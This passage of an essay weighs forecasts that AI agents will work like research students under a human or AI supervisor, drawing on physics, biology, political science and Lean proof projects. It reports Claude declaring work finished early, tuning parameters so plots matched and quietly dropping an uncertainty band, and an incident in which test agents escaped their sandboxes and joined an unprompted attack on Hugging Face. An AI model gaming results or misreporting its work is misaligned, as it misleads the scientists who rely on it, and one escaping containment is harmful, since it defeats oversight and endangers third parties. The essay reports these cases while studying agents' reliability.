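# When AI systems could supervise research teams of AI agents: the forecasts and the evidence that would test them

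## What running AI agents like a professor's students means

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools, so that it can carry out tasks with many steps. Scientists now give agents whole pieces of research, such as calculations, simulations, data analysis and drafts of papers. Some expect that research groups will soon direct many agents at once, much as a professor directs undergraduates. Some also expect an AI to take over the professor's role. Both forecasts are based on a comparison with universities, where one can ask about, and sometimes measure, a professor's time, a student's ability and a group's output.

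### Agents, subagents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. It acts through a program that the AI company Anthropic calls an agent harness. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. If the model's reply contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies with an answer. The harness also supplies files and notes as the agent's memory, because the model retains nothing between sessions.

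One of the tools may start another agent, usually called a subagent, as in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026). The subagent gets its task from the agent that started it and reports back when it has finished. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) shows a single agent more than eight hours into a session, with six neural network training runs going in parallel. The paper's longest session lasted over 20 hours without anyone stepping in.

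### What a professor does for a beginner

The professor's first job is to pick a project that will probably succeed. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who supervised a model through a research paper in December 2025, starts his own new researchers on follow-ups to earlier studies, where the methods exist and the end point is clear. He can then check their work and quickly correct them when they go off track. Della Corte, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Training undergraduate research assistants with an outcome-oriented and skill-based mentoring strategy*, look for much the same things in an undergraduate project: a clear problem, literature that a newcomer can find, a plan and firm deadlines.

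After that, the professor breaks the problem into steps, meets the student periodically, checks the student's work and decides what to do next. The professor is also responsible for the paper. Schwartz remarks that students often appear as authors of work they cannot fully follow, and that everyone knows the professor is at fault when something turns out wrong.

Seto (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Reproducible Human-in-the-Loop Environmental Health Research*, gives an agent the role of a junior trainee. The agent cleans the data or drafts the code, and a human investigator reviews each stage before the next one begins. Seto notes that, unlike a trainee, an agent has no independent judgement, cannot be held accountable and does not accumulate experience. The last difference matters because a summer of a professor's corrections makes a student better but leaves an agent with,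 at most, a longer file of instructions. To get a better agent, the professor has to wait for the next model.

### Two claims in one phrase

"Running agents like students" can mean two arrangements. In a human-led agent group, a person chooses the problems and judges the results, and several agents do the work. In an AI-led agent group, a model supervises the agents. It assigns tasks, reviews results and, in the strongest form, chooses the problems.

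A student-sized project is a well-defined piece of research of the kind a beginner gets, stated with the hours it would take a person. For example, a 40-hour project might be to find out for which stars an existing neural network makes poor predictions. The network predicts a star's spectrum (how bright its light is at each wavelength) from the star's temperature and chemical make-up. The routine method is to run the network on stars whose spectra are known, sort the errors by temperature and composition, plot them and look for a cause.

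| Task | Human-led agent group | AI-led agent group |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | The professor picks the question | In the strongest form, a model picks it from many candidates; otherwise a person still supplies it |
| Break it into steps | The professor writes the plan, or approves one that an agent drafts | A supervising model writes the plan |
| Do the work | One agent runs the network, another sorts the errors, a third draws the plots | The same |
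| Check the result | The professor studies the plots and asks how the agents prepared the test data | The supervising model does this, perhaps with a fresh agent to repeat the analysis |
| Decide what comes next | The professor | The supervising model |
| Answer for the paper | The professor | Still a person |

A real project comes close to this arrangement. In *AI Agents as a Research Team*, Gebran and Bentley (2026) extended a network that predicts stellar spectra, using an orchestrator agent and eight specialist roles, including a programmer, a literature scout, a figure artist and a critic of the scientific claims. The orchestrator proposed milestones and assigned tasks. Gebran and Bentley approved or changed each milestone and decided what went into the manuscript. So a group can still be human-led when a model assigns the tasks, as long as a person sets the goal and judges the results.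 The agents also noticed that a test had scaled its data differently from the training, which gave an average error of about 0.024, compared with 0.0037 when the scales matched. Gebran and Bentley accepted the second figure.

Gebran and Bentley say the analysis, figures and first draft took less than a week, starting from a database and code they already had. They had no human team to compare with, so their project illustrates a division of labour but is not evidence that it saves time. Their account of who did what is based on a summary that the orchestrator wrote afterwards.

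Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues (2026) gave the professor's job to a model in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins*. Proposer agents suggested questions about quantum spins in diamond. Another agent, acting as principal investigator (the scientist who heads a group), rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours. It then derived the theory for the question it had accepted, and rejected a first experimental design because the results could not have distinguished that theory from a simpler one. When a run met every accuracy target but failed its controls, the agent classed it as inconclusive. Humans built the apparatus and set the safety limits.

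Even here, the proposers' instructions required mathematically substantive questions in machine learning or information science, with physics essential to them. Humans can therefore leave more or less of the choice of problem to the agents. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that in earlier demonstrations humans chose the research area and picked which outputs to show. Fujimura's own system formulated its questions itself and completed five consecutive runs from question to finished paper. During development, though, changes to the one or two sentences that set the research area went along with large shifts in the topics of the questions. Whoever writes those sentences still does some of the professor's job, possibly the most influential part. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave their agents a scope and a standing order to make progress, but no scientific ideas,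 which is about as little direction as one can give while still setting a topic.

### Two scales for the agents

Schwartz uses the years of graduate school to measure how hard a project an agent can manage. In his department, first-year theory students mostly take courses. Second-year students get a well-defined project that has a known method and that their advisor can check. More senior students work on open-ended problems, where they have to choose a direction, decide which approximations matter and sometimes discover that the original question was the wrong one. He says models reached first-year level around August 2025, when GPT-5 could do the coursework, and second-year level in December 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. He bases the second date on one calculation in his own speciality, which he was confident he could have done himself.

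Zimmer and colleagues measure something else, namely how much the person leaves to the machine. Their scale has five levels:

- Level 0, classical: the researcher uses no AI.
- Level 1, consultant: the researcher asks a chatbot questions and evaluates the answers.
- Level 2, typist: the model writes code or text but does not run it, and the researcher reviews every piece.
- Level 3, collaborator: an agent writes, runs and corrects the code for one task. The researcher reviews the output and assigns the next task.
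- Level 4, research associate: an agent follows a research plan for hours or days, running one experiment after another, while the researcher looks in from time to time to steer and audit.

Even at level 4, the top of the scale, the researcher supplies the question and an outline of the plan. The scale has no level for a model that picks its own problems. Zimmer and colleagues designed their framework this way to keep the researcher as principal investigator.

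A project's place on one scale doesn't determine its place on the other. Schwartz's calculation was a second-year project, but he ran much of it at something like level 3. After an early crash, he told the model to do one task at a time, write a summary and let him look before it went on. An agent that finished the same project at level 4 would have shown much more ability, even though "second-year student" would describe both agents.

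### What human groups and their undergraduates produce

For *Research groups* (2015), Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker emailed 2,849 academics in British biology departments and got usable answers from 398 heads of groups. The average group had 7.3 members, including its head, 3.0 PhD students and 2.1 postdocs (researchers who already have a doctorate). The largest had 31 members. The average group published 22 papers over five years.

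Larger groups published more, but less than in proportion. Papers rose roughly as group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about one and a half times as much (2^0.57 ≈ 1.48). It would be natural to conclude that big groups waste people. Cook and colleagues tested this on the raw counts and found that a straight line did the job, with no significant gain from letting it bend:

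papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the head)

Each additional group member was associated with about two more papers, in both small and large groups. Output per person falls as groups grow because the first ten or so papers, which Cook and colleagues credit to the head, are divided among more people. If agents were like group members, a professor could keep adding them at a steady return, at least up to 30, but the data include no groups of a hundred. Group size also explained less than a fifth of the variation in papers, and the average paper had more than nine authors, many of them presumably from other groups.

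Other research does not settle how returns change as research teams grow. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, a literature review, lists twelve papers on research teams that each reach one overall conclusion. Three found diminishing returns, three increasing and three constant, while two found that medium-sized teams did best and one was unclear. Estimates of typical team size also differ, depending on who is counted. *Rate of publication hastens, but number of publications slows academic promotion* reports that only 9 to 10% of full professors, and a smaller share of lower-ranked academics, belong to groups of six or more, but it appears to count co-authors rather than the people in the laboratory.

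Cook and colleagues did not ask about undergraduates, who are supposed to be the model for the agents. Undergraduates need more training and more one-on-one time than graduate students, according to *High impact*, a study of psychology faculty who publish with undergraduates. In *The Mentoring Experience*, Luchini-Colbry, Steinke-Wawrzynski and Shannahan (2014) surveyed mentors after a ten-week summer programme at Michigan State University. Of the 56 who answered, 58% said they spent one to five hours a week with their student, and 25% said six to ten. For a student who works full time, one to five hours a week is one hour of mentoring for every 8 to 40 hours of work. These are mentors' own estimates, from fewer than half of those invited.

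Professors who take on many undergraduates usually put someone between themselves and the students. *Exploring Team-Based Undergraduate Research to Expand Opportunities* (Wylie, Prybutok and Pozzo, 2026) describes a chemical engineering laboratory at the University of Washington that took 14 undergraduates in three teams. Four graduate students mentored the teams, and each team met the professor for one hour a week. These meetings took three hours of the professor's week, but the mentoring also took graduate students' time, which the paper does not report in hours. In a group of AI agents, the obvious choice for the mentors' role is another model, so a human-led group that grows large enough will probably take on some features of an AI-led one.

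The best numbers on what students deliver are old. *Evaluation of NSF Support for Undergraduate Research Opportunities* (Russell, 2006) reports surveys from 2003 to 2005 for the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Among undergraduates in the NSF's own programmes, 30% had been an author of a paper submitted to a journal, after a median of 15 months of research. The share was 8 to 13% among social science students and those without federal sponsorship. Most students had collected or analysed data, but far fewer had designed their project.

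Professors do not seem to supervise undergraduates for the research output. In Russell's surveys, 75% of faculty mentors said they got a lot of personal satisfaction from working with undergraduates, and only 37% said it let them expand their research. Among the Michigan State mentors, 96% agreed that their student had contributed positively to their research, but even a small contribution would count, and the keenest mentors were probably the most likely to reply. Personal satisfaction would not be a reason to pay for an agent, so an agent that was as productive as a typical undergraduate and as much trouble to supervise would be a poor research tool.

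There is no good figure for how much research a professor gets for each hour spent supervising an undergraduate, which is the quantity that matters most to the comparison. The Michigan State survey reports hours but no output, and the NSF surveys, which do report papers, leave out mentoring hours. There is also no good figure for how many undergraduates a typical professor directs.

### "Soon", "research groups" and "undergraduate"

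A forecast that research groups will "soon" run agents like undergraduates cannot be proven wrong, because it has no deadline. It needs one, particularly in a field where Schwartz saw models advance by a year of graduate school in about four months.

"Research groups" could mean one group or most of them. If one is enough, Gebran and Bentley have arguably fulfilled the human-led forecast already. If it means most groups, whether the forecast is fulfilled depends heavily on the field. Gebran and Bentley did their project entirely on computers, but many of the biology groups in Cook's sample need someone at the bench, and even the AI-led laboratory of Mansouri and colleagues needed people to assemble it.

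"Undergraduate" is the least precise of the three. In Della Corte's laboratory at Brigham Young University, a newcomer reads 100 to 150 papers for a literature review. Students who stay go on to design a project and then lead one, and the top 5% or so train other undergraduates, a stage that Della Corte and colleagues compare to a PhD. Schwartz's second-year students already have a degree. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree on whether it works like an undergraduate. They could bet on it if they specified the project, the hours it takes a person, how often a supervisor may step in, a date, and a share of the groups in a particular field.

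## The view that one researcher can already direct many agents

The best case for human-led groups of agents comes from scientists who already work this way. A physicist, a computational biologist and a political scientist have each described their methods in detail, and two companies have used dozens of agents to turn famous mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Nearly all of them are reporting on their own work. Anthropic published Schwartz's two essays and makes the model he used.

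### One physicist, one agent, one paper

Schwartz's December 2025 calculation was about collisions between electrons and positrons. Physicists summarize the shape of the debris with a single number, the C-parameter. The usual approximations break down at a kink in its distribution called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was to fix the prediction there. Schwartz first asked the leading models for the whole paper in one prompt. They all failed, so he looked for a series of prompts that would get a model through it, like the instructions one gives a talented student.

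Under the rules he set, he could only give text prompts to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. He could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work he had got from GPT or Gemini through text prompts. He could tell Claude that something was wrong, but a model had to do the physics.

Schwartz first had Claude, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each write a plan. The models merged the best parts, and Claude broke the result into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude then took the tasks in order, writing up each task in a separate file and each stage in a summary file, and it read its earlier summary before going on. The files let Claude look things up, and Schwartz found that models work much better that way than when they have to hold things in memory. The first pass through the stages took about two and a half hours. He still had to keep watch, because Claude declared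 the first stage finished after 7 of its 14 tasks.

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft, with plots in which theory and simulation agreed. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. He had asked for a band around the main curve to show three kinds of uncertainty, but Claude had dropped one kind because it looked too large, and then smoothed the curve.

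The most serious mistake was in the factorization formula, on which everything else in the paper depended. The formula splits the prediction into simpler pieces that can be calculated separately. Claude had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, and the result looked natural enough that Schwartz missed the problem at first. He took hours to confirm what was wrong. He then needed only two sentences to tell Claude which part to derive again from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what followed from it. Only someone who knew the subject about as well as Schwartz, who has written a textbook on it, could have given that instruction.

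Schwartz also had to tell Claude which checks to run. He named the standard ones in his field, such as whether the new formula agrees with simpler ones where both apply, and each check exposed more bugs. He estimates that a student new to such a check might take two weeks to do it, while Claude took about five minutes. He then had Claude write out every calculation in full and gave the results to GPT and Gemini. The models caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but in a few places all three had missed the same terms, so Schwartz also went through the calculations himself.

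### Was it ten times faster?

Schwartz says that Claude accelerated his research tenfold. In an appendix to the essay, Anthropic reports 270 sessions, 51,248 messages, 110 drafts, about 36 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. That is around 15 messages per minute of oversight, so most were presumably passed automatically between the model and its tools.

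He estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. One can compare these estimates with what he spent in several ways:

| Comparison | Without AI | With Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, Schwartz alone | 13–22 weeks | 2 weeks | 6.5–11 |
| Calendar time, Schwartz and a student | 52–104 weeks | 2 weeks | 26–52 |
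| Schwartz's hours, if he worked alone full time | 520–870 | 50–60 | 9–17 |
| Schwartz's hours, if he met a student for one hour a week | 52–104 | 50–60 | 1–2 |

The 40-hour week in the third row and the weekly hour in the fourth are assumptions, not Schwartz's figures. "Tenfold" is towards the top of the range for calendar time and near the bottom of the range for hours, so it is a fair summary of his estimates. But they are only one enthusiastic person's estimates of how long hypothetical work would have taken him.

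The last row is the most relevant to the comparison with students. Claude may have needed about as much of Schwartz's attention as a student would have needed over a year. Schwartz got the paper in two weeks and could then start another, but the project did not train a student to be a physicist.

This evidence comes from one professor working mostly with one agent. It shows that an agent can do a student-sized project under close supervision, which is one thing the forecast requires. It doesn't show that a professor can supervise many agents, though Schwartz says he now keeps four or five projects going at once.

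### Finding problems that suit the model

Schwartz predicted that models would reach PhD level by about March 2027, but by October 2026 he had stopped trying to make them work like students. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes looking instead for problems that suit the model. Typically, a field is stuck on a calculation that mathematicians or physicists already know how to do, but nobody in the field knows this. A model that has read widely and programs well has an advantage on such problems.

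His main tool is BootLoops, a harness for exact calculations that works with models from several companies. He first used it on Feynman integrals, which physicists need in order to predict what happens in particle collisions. Solving one of the hardest can be enough for a doctoral thesis. The method works out what general form the answer must take, computes the integral numerically to very many digits at a few points, and uses those digits to determine the unknown coefficients, which avoids doing the integral directly.

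As a toy example, suppose a researcher guesses that a number equals *a*π² + *b* log 2, where *a* and *b* are simple fractions. Twenty digits of the number are enough to find *a* and *b*, and the next ten show whether the guess about the form was right. The paper *BootLoops* (2026) describes exact formulas for the integrals as "hard to produce and easy to check", because one can evaluate the integral numerically without knowing the formula. A model can adjust a plot until it looks right, but it has no comparable way to fake thirty matching digits, so Claude's worst habit from December did little harm in the kind of problem Schwartz had found.

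DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, says that Schwartz and Claude solved 30 integrals within weeks, of which 15 were new and 15 were known results reached by a new route. Similar integrals turn up in statistics, ecology and genetics, so the project spread. In three months Schwartz and 19 collaborators considered about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

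That is about seven manuscripts per person per year, compared with 0.6 published papers in the average British biology group that Cook and colleagues surveyed. The true advantage must be smaller, because no one has reported that journals have accepted most of these manuscripts, the collaborators may have had help from their own groups, and biologists spend much of their time at the bench. Still, only a very large correction would remove a twelvefold difference.

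Schwartz could see at once whether Claude's claimed breakthroughs in his own field were nonsense, as they often were, but outside physics he could not tell. DeepTech reports that he began asking specialists, who nearly always answered that the technical work was sound but the result was not very interesting.

In ecology, for example, neutral theory proposes that chance alone could explain the mix of tree species in a forest, through random births, deaths and migration. An equation from 2005 offered an exact test of this, but Zinner (2026) explains in *The Grind Makes the Scientist* that it took too much computation to apply to a real forest. Claude completed the calculation for Barro Colorado Island in Panama, and the result indicated that the mix of species there changes 4.5 times faster than neutral theory allows.

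James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory, admired the technique but told Schwartz that it wouldn't impress most ecologists, because they already knew that real forests are not neutral. He suggested subtracting what chance explains and studying the remainder, which would show the effects of competition and natural selection. The collaborators then built a simple model of the life of trees that fits the data closely.

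Much the same happened in genetics. Claude solved a formula from 1992 about rare mutations and applied it to DNA from about 730,000 people. Schwartz's Harvard colleague Michael Desai thought the question had limited value and proposed studying pairs of neighbouring mutations instead. Gene conversion, in which one copy of a stretch of DNA overwrites another, turned out to explain about 95% of the departures from the standard model in the genomes of 113 Gambians.

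The new approach produced far more research but also needed more professors. In December one physicist had been enough, because he could judge both whether the answer was right and whether it mattered. With BootLoops, the digits could be used for much of the checking for correctness, but every field still needed someone like O'Dwyer or Desai to judge whether the answers mattered.

### Matsen's loop of ideas and experiments

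Erick Matsen, who leads a computational biology group at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, has a set-up closer to a professor with a roomful of students. Many agents work in parallel, each in its own copy of the group's code. Matsen Group's *Bipartite* describes the software, which he built around the idea that the manuscript should always give the true state of a project. A piece of work goes through it as follows:

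1. Matsen and an agent discuss the manuscript and the latest results, and turn an idea into a written task on GitHub, the website where the group keeps its code.
2. An agent checks the task before any work begins.
3. Another agent carries it out, with a subagent to push it along.
4. Several subagents review the code from different angles, and a sceptical agent tries to refute any surprising conclusion.
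5. Matsen reviews the work before it joins the project, and the new results go back into the discussion.

A person is involved only in the first and last steps. Matsen could have automated more but chose not to. Agents may propose tasks they come across, but he decides which to pursue, and he says he has to redirect the work a good fraction of the time.

Another agent compares the manuscript with the code and looks for mismatches, such as a formula that the program no longer follows. It has found bugs in code written by people, including Matsen. He wants to direct the project from the manuscript, so the manuscript has to describe what the code does.

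Matsen argues that professors have always put their names to code they have not read, which is his answer to scientists who will object that they should not. He asks whether anyone knows a group leader who reads every line their group produces. His own group formally reviews its code, which he considers unusual, but even those reviews are limited in depth. He says group leaders look at results with suspicion, notice anomalies and read the manuscript carefully, and that they can do all of this when working with agents.

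I find no flaw in this as a description of professors, but it leaves out the student.

When a professor doesn't read a student's code, the student has still read it and expects to have to explain it. That accountability was missing when an agent produced Schwartz's smoothed curve. Matsen partly agrees. He warns that users still have to read and need to know what good code looks like, and he is glad to have colleagues who enjoy catching Claude's mistakes. His sceptical agents should help too, but he gives no figures for how many errors they catch or miss, or for how much more his group now produces.

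Agents don't learn from a professor's corrections, but Matsen's experience makes this look like a less serious problem. He spent years writing guidelines for his group, down to the verb tense for each section of a paper, and he is fairly confident that only one person ever read them. The agents apply them automatically. A file of instructions may work better than a student's memory for any lesson that a professor can write down.

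The system uses a lot of tokens, which Matsen can afford because he has generous funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. It also disrupted his sleep for several months.

### Hall's plan for dozens of agents per scholar

In Free Systems' *The 100x Research Institution*, the Stanford political scientist Andrew Hall proposes a larger effort, an institute where a handful of senior scholars each direct dozens of agents, and eventually hundreds. The scholars would supply the questions, judgement and interpretation, while the agents would collect data, run the analyses, test whether the results hold up and review the literature. Hall thinks one person might then run a programme that now takes a team of five or ten.

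This is a plan, and the main evidence for it is a single study. Hall gave Claude his 2020 paper on voting by mail and asked it to reproduce the findings from scratch and extend them with new data. Claude finished in under an hour, for about $10.

Hall then commissioned an audit from Graham Straus, a PhD student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had not worked on the project. Straus did the extension himself without AI, collecting the data from primary sources and writing his own code. He compared his estimates with Claude's, then went through Claude's code line by line.

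The two sets of estimates were very close. Claude got the timing of the voting reform right for 29 of 30 California counties, and the correlation between its data and Straus's was above 0.999. But it missed some races, left out calculations it had the data for, and documented its work poorly.

Hall estimates that a very skilled graduate student would need two full days for the same extension, which at $65 an hour comes to $1,040, about a hundred times what Claude cost. But the audit took Straus several days. If every study needed an audit like that, using Claude would cost more than having the student do the work. The hundredfold saving depends on auditing a few studies thoroughly and trusting the rest, or on finding a much cheaper check.

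One good audit is not enough to justify that trust, particularly when the task was so favourable, because Hall had already published the method and the original answer. He says Claude tended to drift on the more novel analyses, which are the kind an ambitious institute would mostly want.

Hall has also built a prototype in which agents propose studies, a panel of models picks the most promising, agents carry them out and another model grades the papers. He used cheap models and reports no discoveries from it. He answered "not yet" to the question of whether he could automate himself. He warns of a flood of confident but wrong papers, a preference for small questions that are easy to verify, and researchers who run many analyses and report only the statistically significant ones.

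### Computer-checked proofs

Results are easiest to check in mathematics. Lean, a proof assistant, automatically checks every step of a proof written as code. Writing the proof is the hard part, because it must include the steps that human readers would fill in for themselves.

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort since 2024 to write a proof in Lean, and people expected the work to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. It contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

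The researcher in charge, Tianyi Peng, builds tools for this kind of work. During the run he contributed little mathematics beyond an occasional priority, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, says Peng had built the platform with Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha.

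Prove2Me records every statement and which others it depends on. An agent can split a hard statement into easier ones, and any other agent can look up which statements are ready to prove. Each proof has its own file, so agents do not interfere with each other's work. In a human group, the professor does much of this coordination, keeping track of where everything stands and what each person should do next. Peng and his colleagues did that job in advance by writing software.

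When the agents had finished, Lean checked the proof, so nobody had to read 13 million lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* notes that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no unproved placeholders. Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, so a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Lean's main mathematical library.

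The agents followed a published, simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they started with a known route to a proof. Buzzard called the result extraordinary, but The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* also reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only what formalization can now do.

Two months later Anthropic repeated the proof with 1,000 agents, no Prove2Me and no researcher to steer them. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that the run took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first run and produced a proof a seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. But people had first given the agents 60 statements to prove, the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that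 the first run had already proved. At least in formal mathematics, then, agents may need no human direction once they have the goal and the main milestones.

Axiom Math, a start-up, took on a much longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification lists all the building blocks of symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. The staff gave the agents a blueprint of the proof to start from. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

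The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The worst was a false key claim in a 1986 argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. According to Huxiu, the repair needed a new theorem, which came out of work with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two experts on the classification. Lean could show that the old argument failed, but Axiom still went to the specialists for help finding another.

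However, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors, eight of them for mathematics, so this was not one researcher directing many agents. Many of the others presumably built the system and did not direct agents from day to day, but the project used dozens of agents, which may have been only a few per person. Much of that effort should carry over to later projects. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

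### An expert and a cheap check

Schwartz was confident that he could have done his calculation himself, and Hall had already done most of his. Matsen directs the kind of work he has led for years. All three also relied on checks they already knew: the standard tests of a formula, a replication by hand, and a skeptical reading of a manuscript. A professor supervising a student's first project is in the same position, which is largely why the comparison with students works as well as it does.

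Peng is the exception. He could not have written the Fermat proof himself in any reasonable time, and he didn't need to understand every part of it, because Lean would reject any wrong step. A good enough automatic check can replace the supervisor's expertise in judging whether a result is correct, but it cannot show that the result is worth having. For the Fermat and classification projects, mathematicians had settled the importance of both theorems decades earlier.

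The projects with dozens of agents, or a thousand, are also the ones where a computer checked the results. Where a person has to judge the results, the evidence consists of one closely supervised agent, a handful of parallel projects, a biologist who doesn't say how many agents he runs, and a plan. One researcher can already direct many agents on work that a program can verify, and these cases make a good argument that one researcher can direct several in the rest of science.

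## The view that an AI can do the supervising too

Schwartz, Matsen and Hall all supervise the agents themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira, of Purdue University, tried giving up that role. In early 2026 they were building software to help researchers direct agents, but by September they had concluded that the agents did better without direction. Their experiment is the main evidence for AI-led groups in everyday science because the agents chose their own problems. Three runs in mathematics, the largest with about 10,000 agents, produced more famous results, but on problems chosen by people.

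### An experiment with no ideas from the professors

Part of the inspiration was a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Agents in its internal hacking tests had escaped from their isolated test environments and set up a message board on the internet. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. Gusev and Bernal Neira wondered what such agents would do if someone gave them a useful problem and left them alone.

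They described a field, gave the agents papers and software, and told them to make progress and not stop. In one early prompt, they asked for new theoretical results on a class of optimization problems and let the agents pursue whichever results they thought would have the most impact. A later prompt was longer, but most of the added instructions were procedural. It allowed up to 15 agents at a time and required subagents with no memory of the work to review the results. The agents also had to keep useful negative results, correct any mistakes they found in earlier work, and continue after obtaining a publishable result.

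The later prompt also told the agents to judge relevance by Bernal Neira's research interests. This guidance was a real contribution, though not a scientific idea, because a professor's publications are a record of years of choosing problems, and the agents could consult them.

Once the agents had enough material, Gusev and Bernal Neira asked for papers. For each stage of a paper, one subagent wrote a draft, five others reviewed it and another fixed the problems, and this repeated until the reviewers found nothing major. The two researchers decided when to ask for papers and Lean proofs, and which topics to write up, based on the agents' recommendations and how much of their subscription allowance was left. They made no scientific corrections.

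The agents worked on five areas of theory, and in a sixth area, catalysis, they proposed laboratory experiments:

| Area | Potential papers | Pages | Example of what the agents report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer nonlinear programming (optimization that mixes whole-number choices with curved relationships) | 22 | 937 | A disproof of a published conjecture, checked in Lean |
| Quantum interior-point methods (optimization on quantum computers) | 15 | 567 | The main obstacle is often loading the data and reading out the answer |
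| Molecular thermodynamics | 4 | 49 | A sharper estimate of how large a heat bath has to be when two phases coexist |
| Transport theory | 2 | 54 | Knowing where defects lie changes how dispersion depends on surface mobility |
| Aggregation kinetics (how clusters of particles join and break up) | 2 | 59 | New bounds for one standard model |
| Catalysis | 8 research programmes | 33 | Four ranked laboratory programmes, with no experiments run |

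Of the 45 potential papers, 22 are complete drafts. Nine more share one long summary document, and 14 exist only as notes.

Most of the runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the leading public models in September 2026, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs involved thousands of subagents over a few weeks, all on one machine, in the ordinary coding harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, or about $18 per potential paper. At per-token prices, the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000, or about $330 per potential paper, which is still far less than a researcher's salary.

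Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review of the output would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they give no figure for its size. Some of the results have Lean proofs, but Gusev and Bernal Neira had not yet confirmed that the formal statements match the claims in the drafts. They judge most of the output to be solid research of ordinary importance, which they say is based on their own reading and not on any measurement.

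The agents did catch some serious mistakes themselves. In one project they computed guaranteed lower bounds for standard test problems in optimization, each with a certificate that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 problems, but an auditing agent later found that the checking program had been accepting steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and rechecked the old records, which left 188 bounds. A new run then certified 203.

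This is what one would want from a supervisor. In December 2025, by contrast, Schwartz had to discover for himself that Claude was adjusting the plots. Some of the original bounds were badly justified, but none turned out to be false. Still, if someone had stopped the run before the audit, the paper would have reported 66 more certified bounds than the agents could eventually support.

According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, agents found every known error in the corpus before a person had looked at it. That could mean the agents are excellent reviewers, or that people have not looked very hard. There is no way to tell without an independent human review of the same material.

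### Whether people slow the agents down

Gusev and Bernal Neira's boldest claim is that their own involvement had been the problem, because it mostly made the agents stop and wait. They had built several generations of research tools in which they directed the work, pointed the agents to the literature and checked each result before letting them continue. None of the tools got far enough for them to judge it. When they dropped the approval steps, they had results within a day.

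Waiting for a human supervisor does slow agents down. If an agent works for ten minutes and then waits an hour for a professor's answer, it is working one seventh of the time, and less if it also has to wait overnight. A supervisor who interrupts the work that often has to improve it a great deal to make up for the delay.

But the experiment does not show that the supervision added too little, because Gusev and Bernal Neira did not run the same models on the same scope with and without a person. Other things changed too. The models improved during 2026, the scopes became as wide as whole fields, and the agents had orders never to stop. The researchers point out that some of their results came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been public for almost two months before they noticed what it could do. This is good evidence that the newest models were not essential, but they used Sol mainly on their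 narrowest topic, and it was newer than the models available when they began building tools.

Measuring productivity by output is also a problem, because any research group would produce drafts faster if its head stopped reading them. Showing that the head was a hindrance would require counting the results that survive review, and most of these results had not yet been reviewed. Matsen, who says he redirects his agents a good fraction of the time, would presumably expect many of the unsupervised projects to be sound work on the wrong questions.

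### Three runs in mathematics

The mathematical runs leave much less doubt about whether the results are correct, because Lean checked them. They differ in how much of the professor's job people did:

| Run | Who chose the problem | Who divided the work | Who checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros of the zeta function, August 2026 | An Anthropic employee named a famous problem, and the model made progress on a related one | The model, among about 60 subagents | Mathematicians, then Lean |
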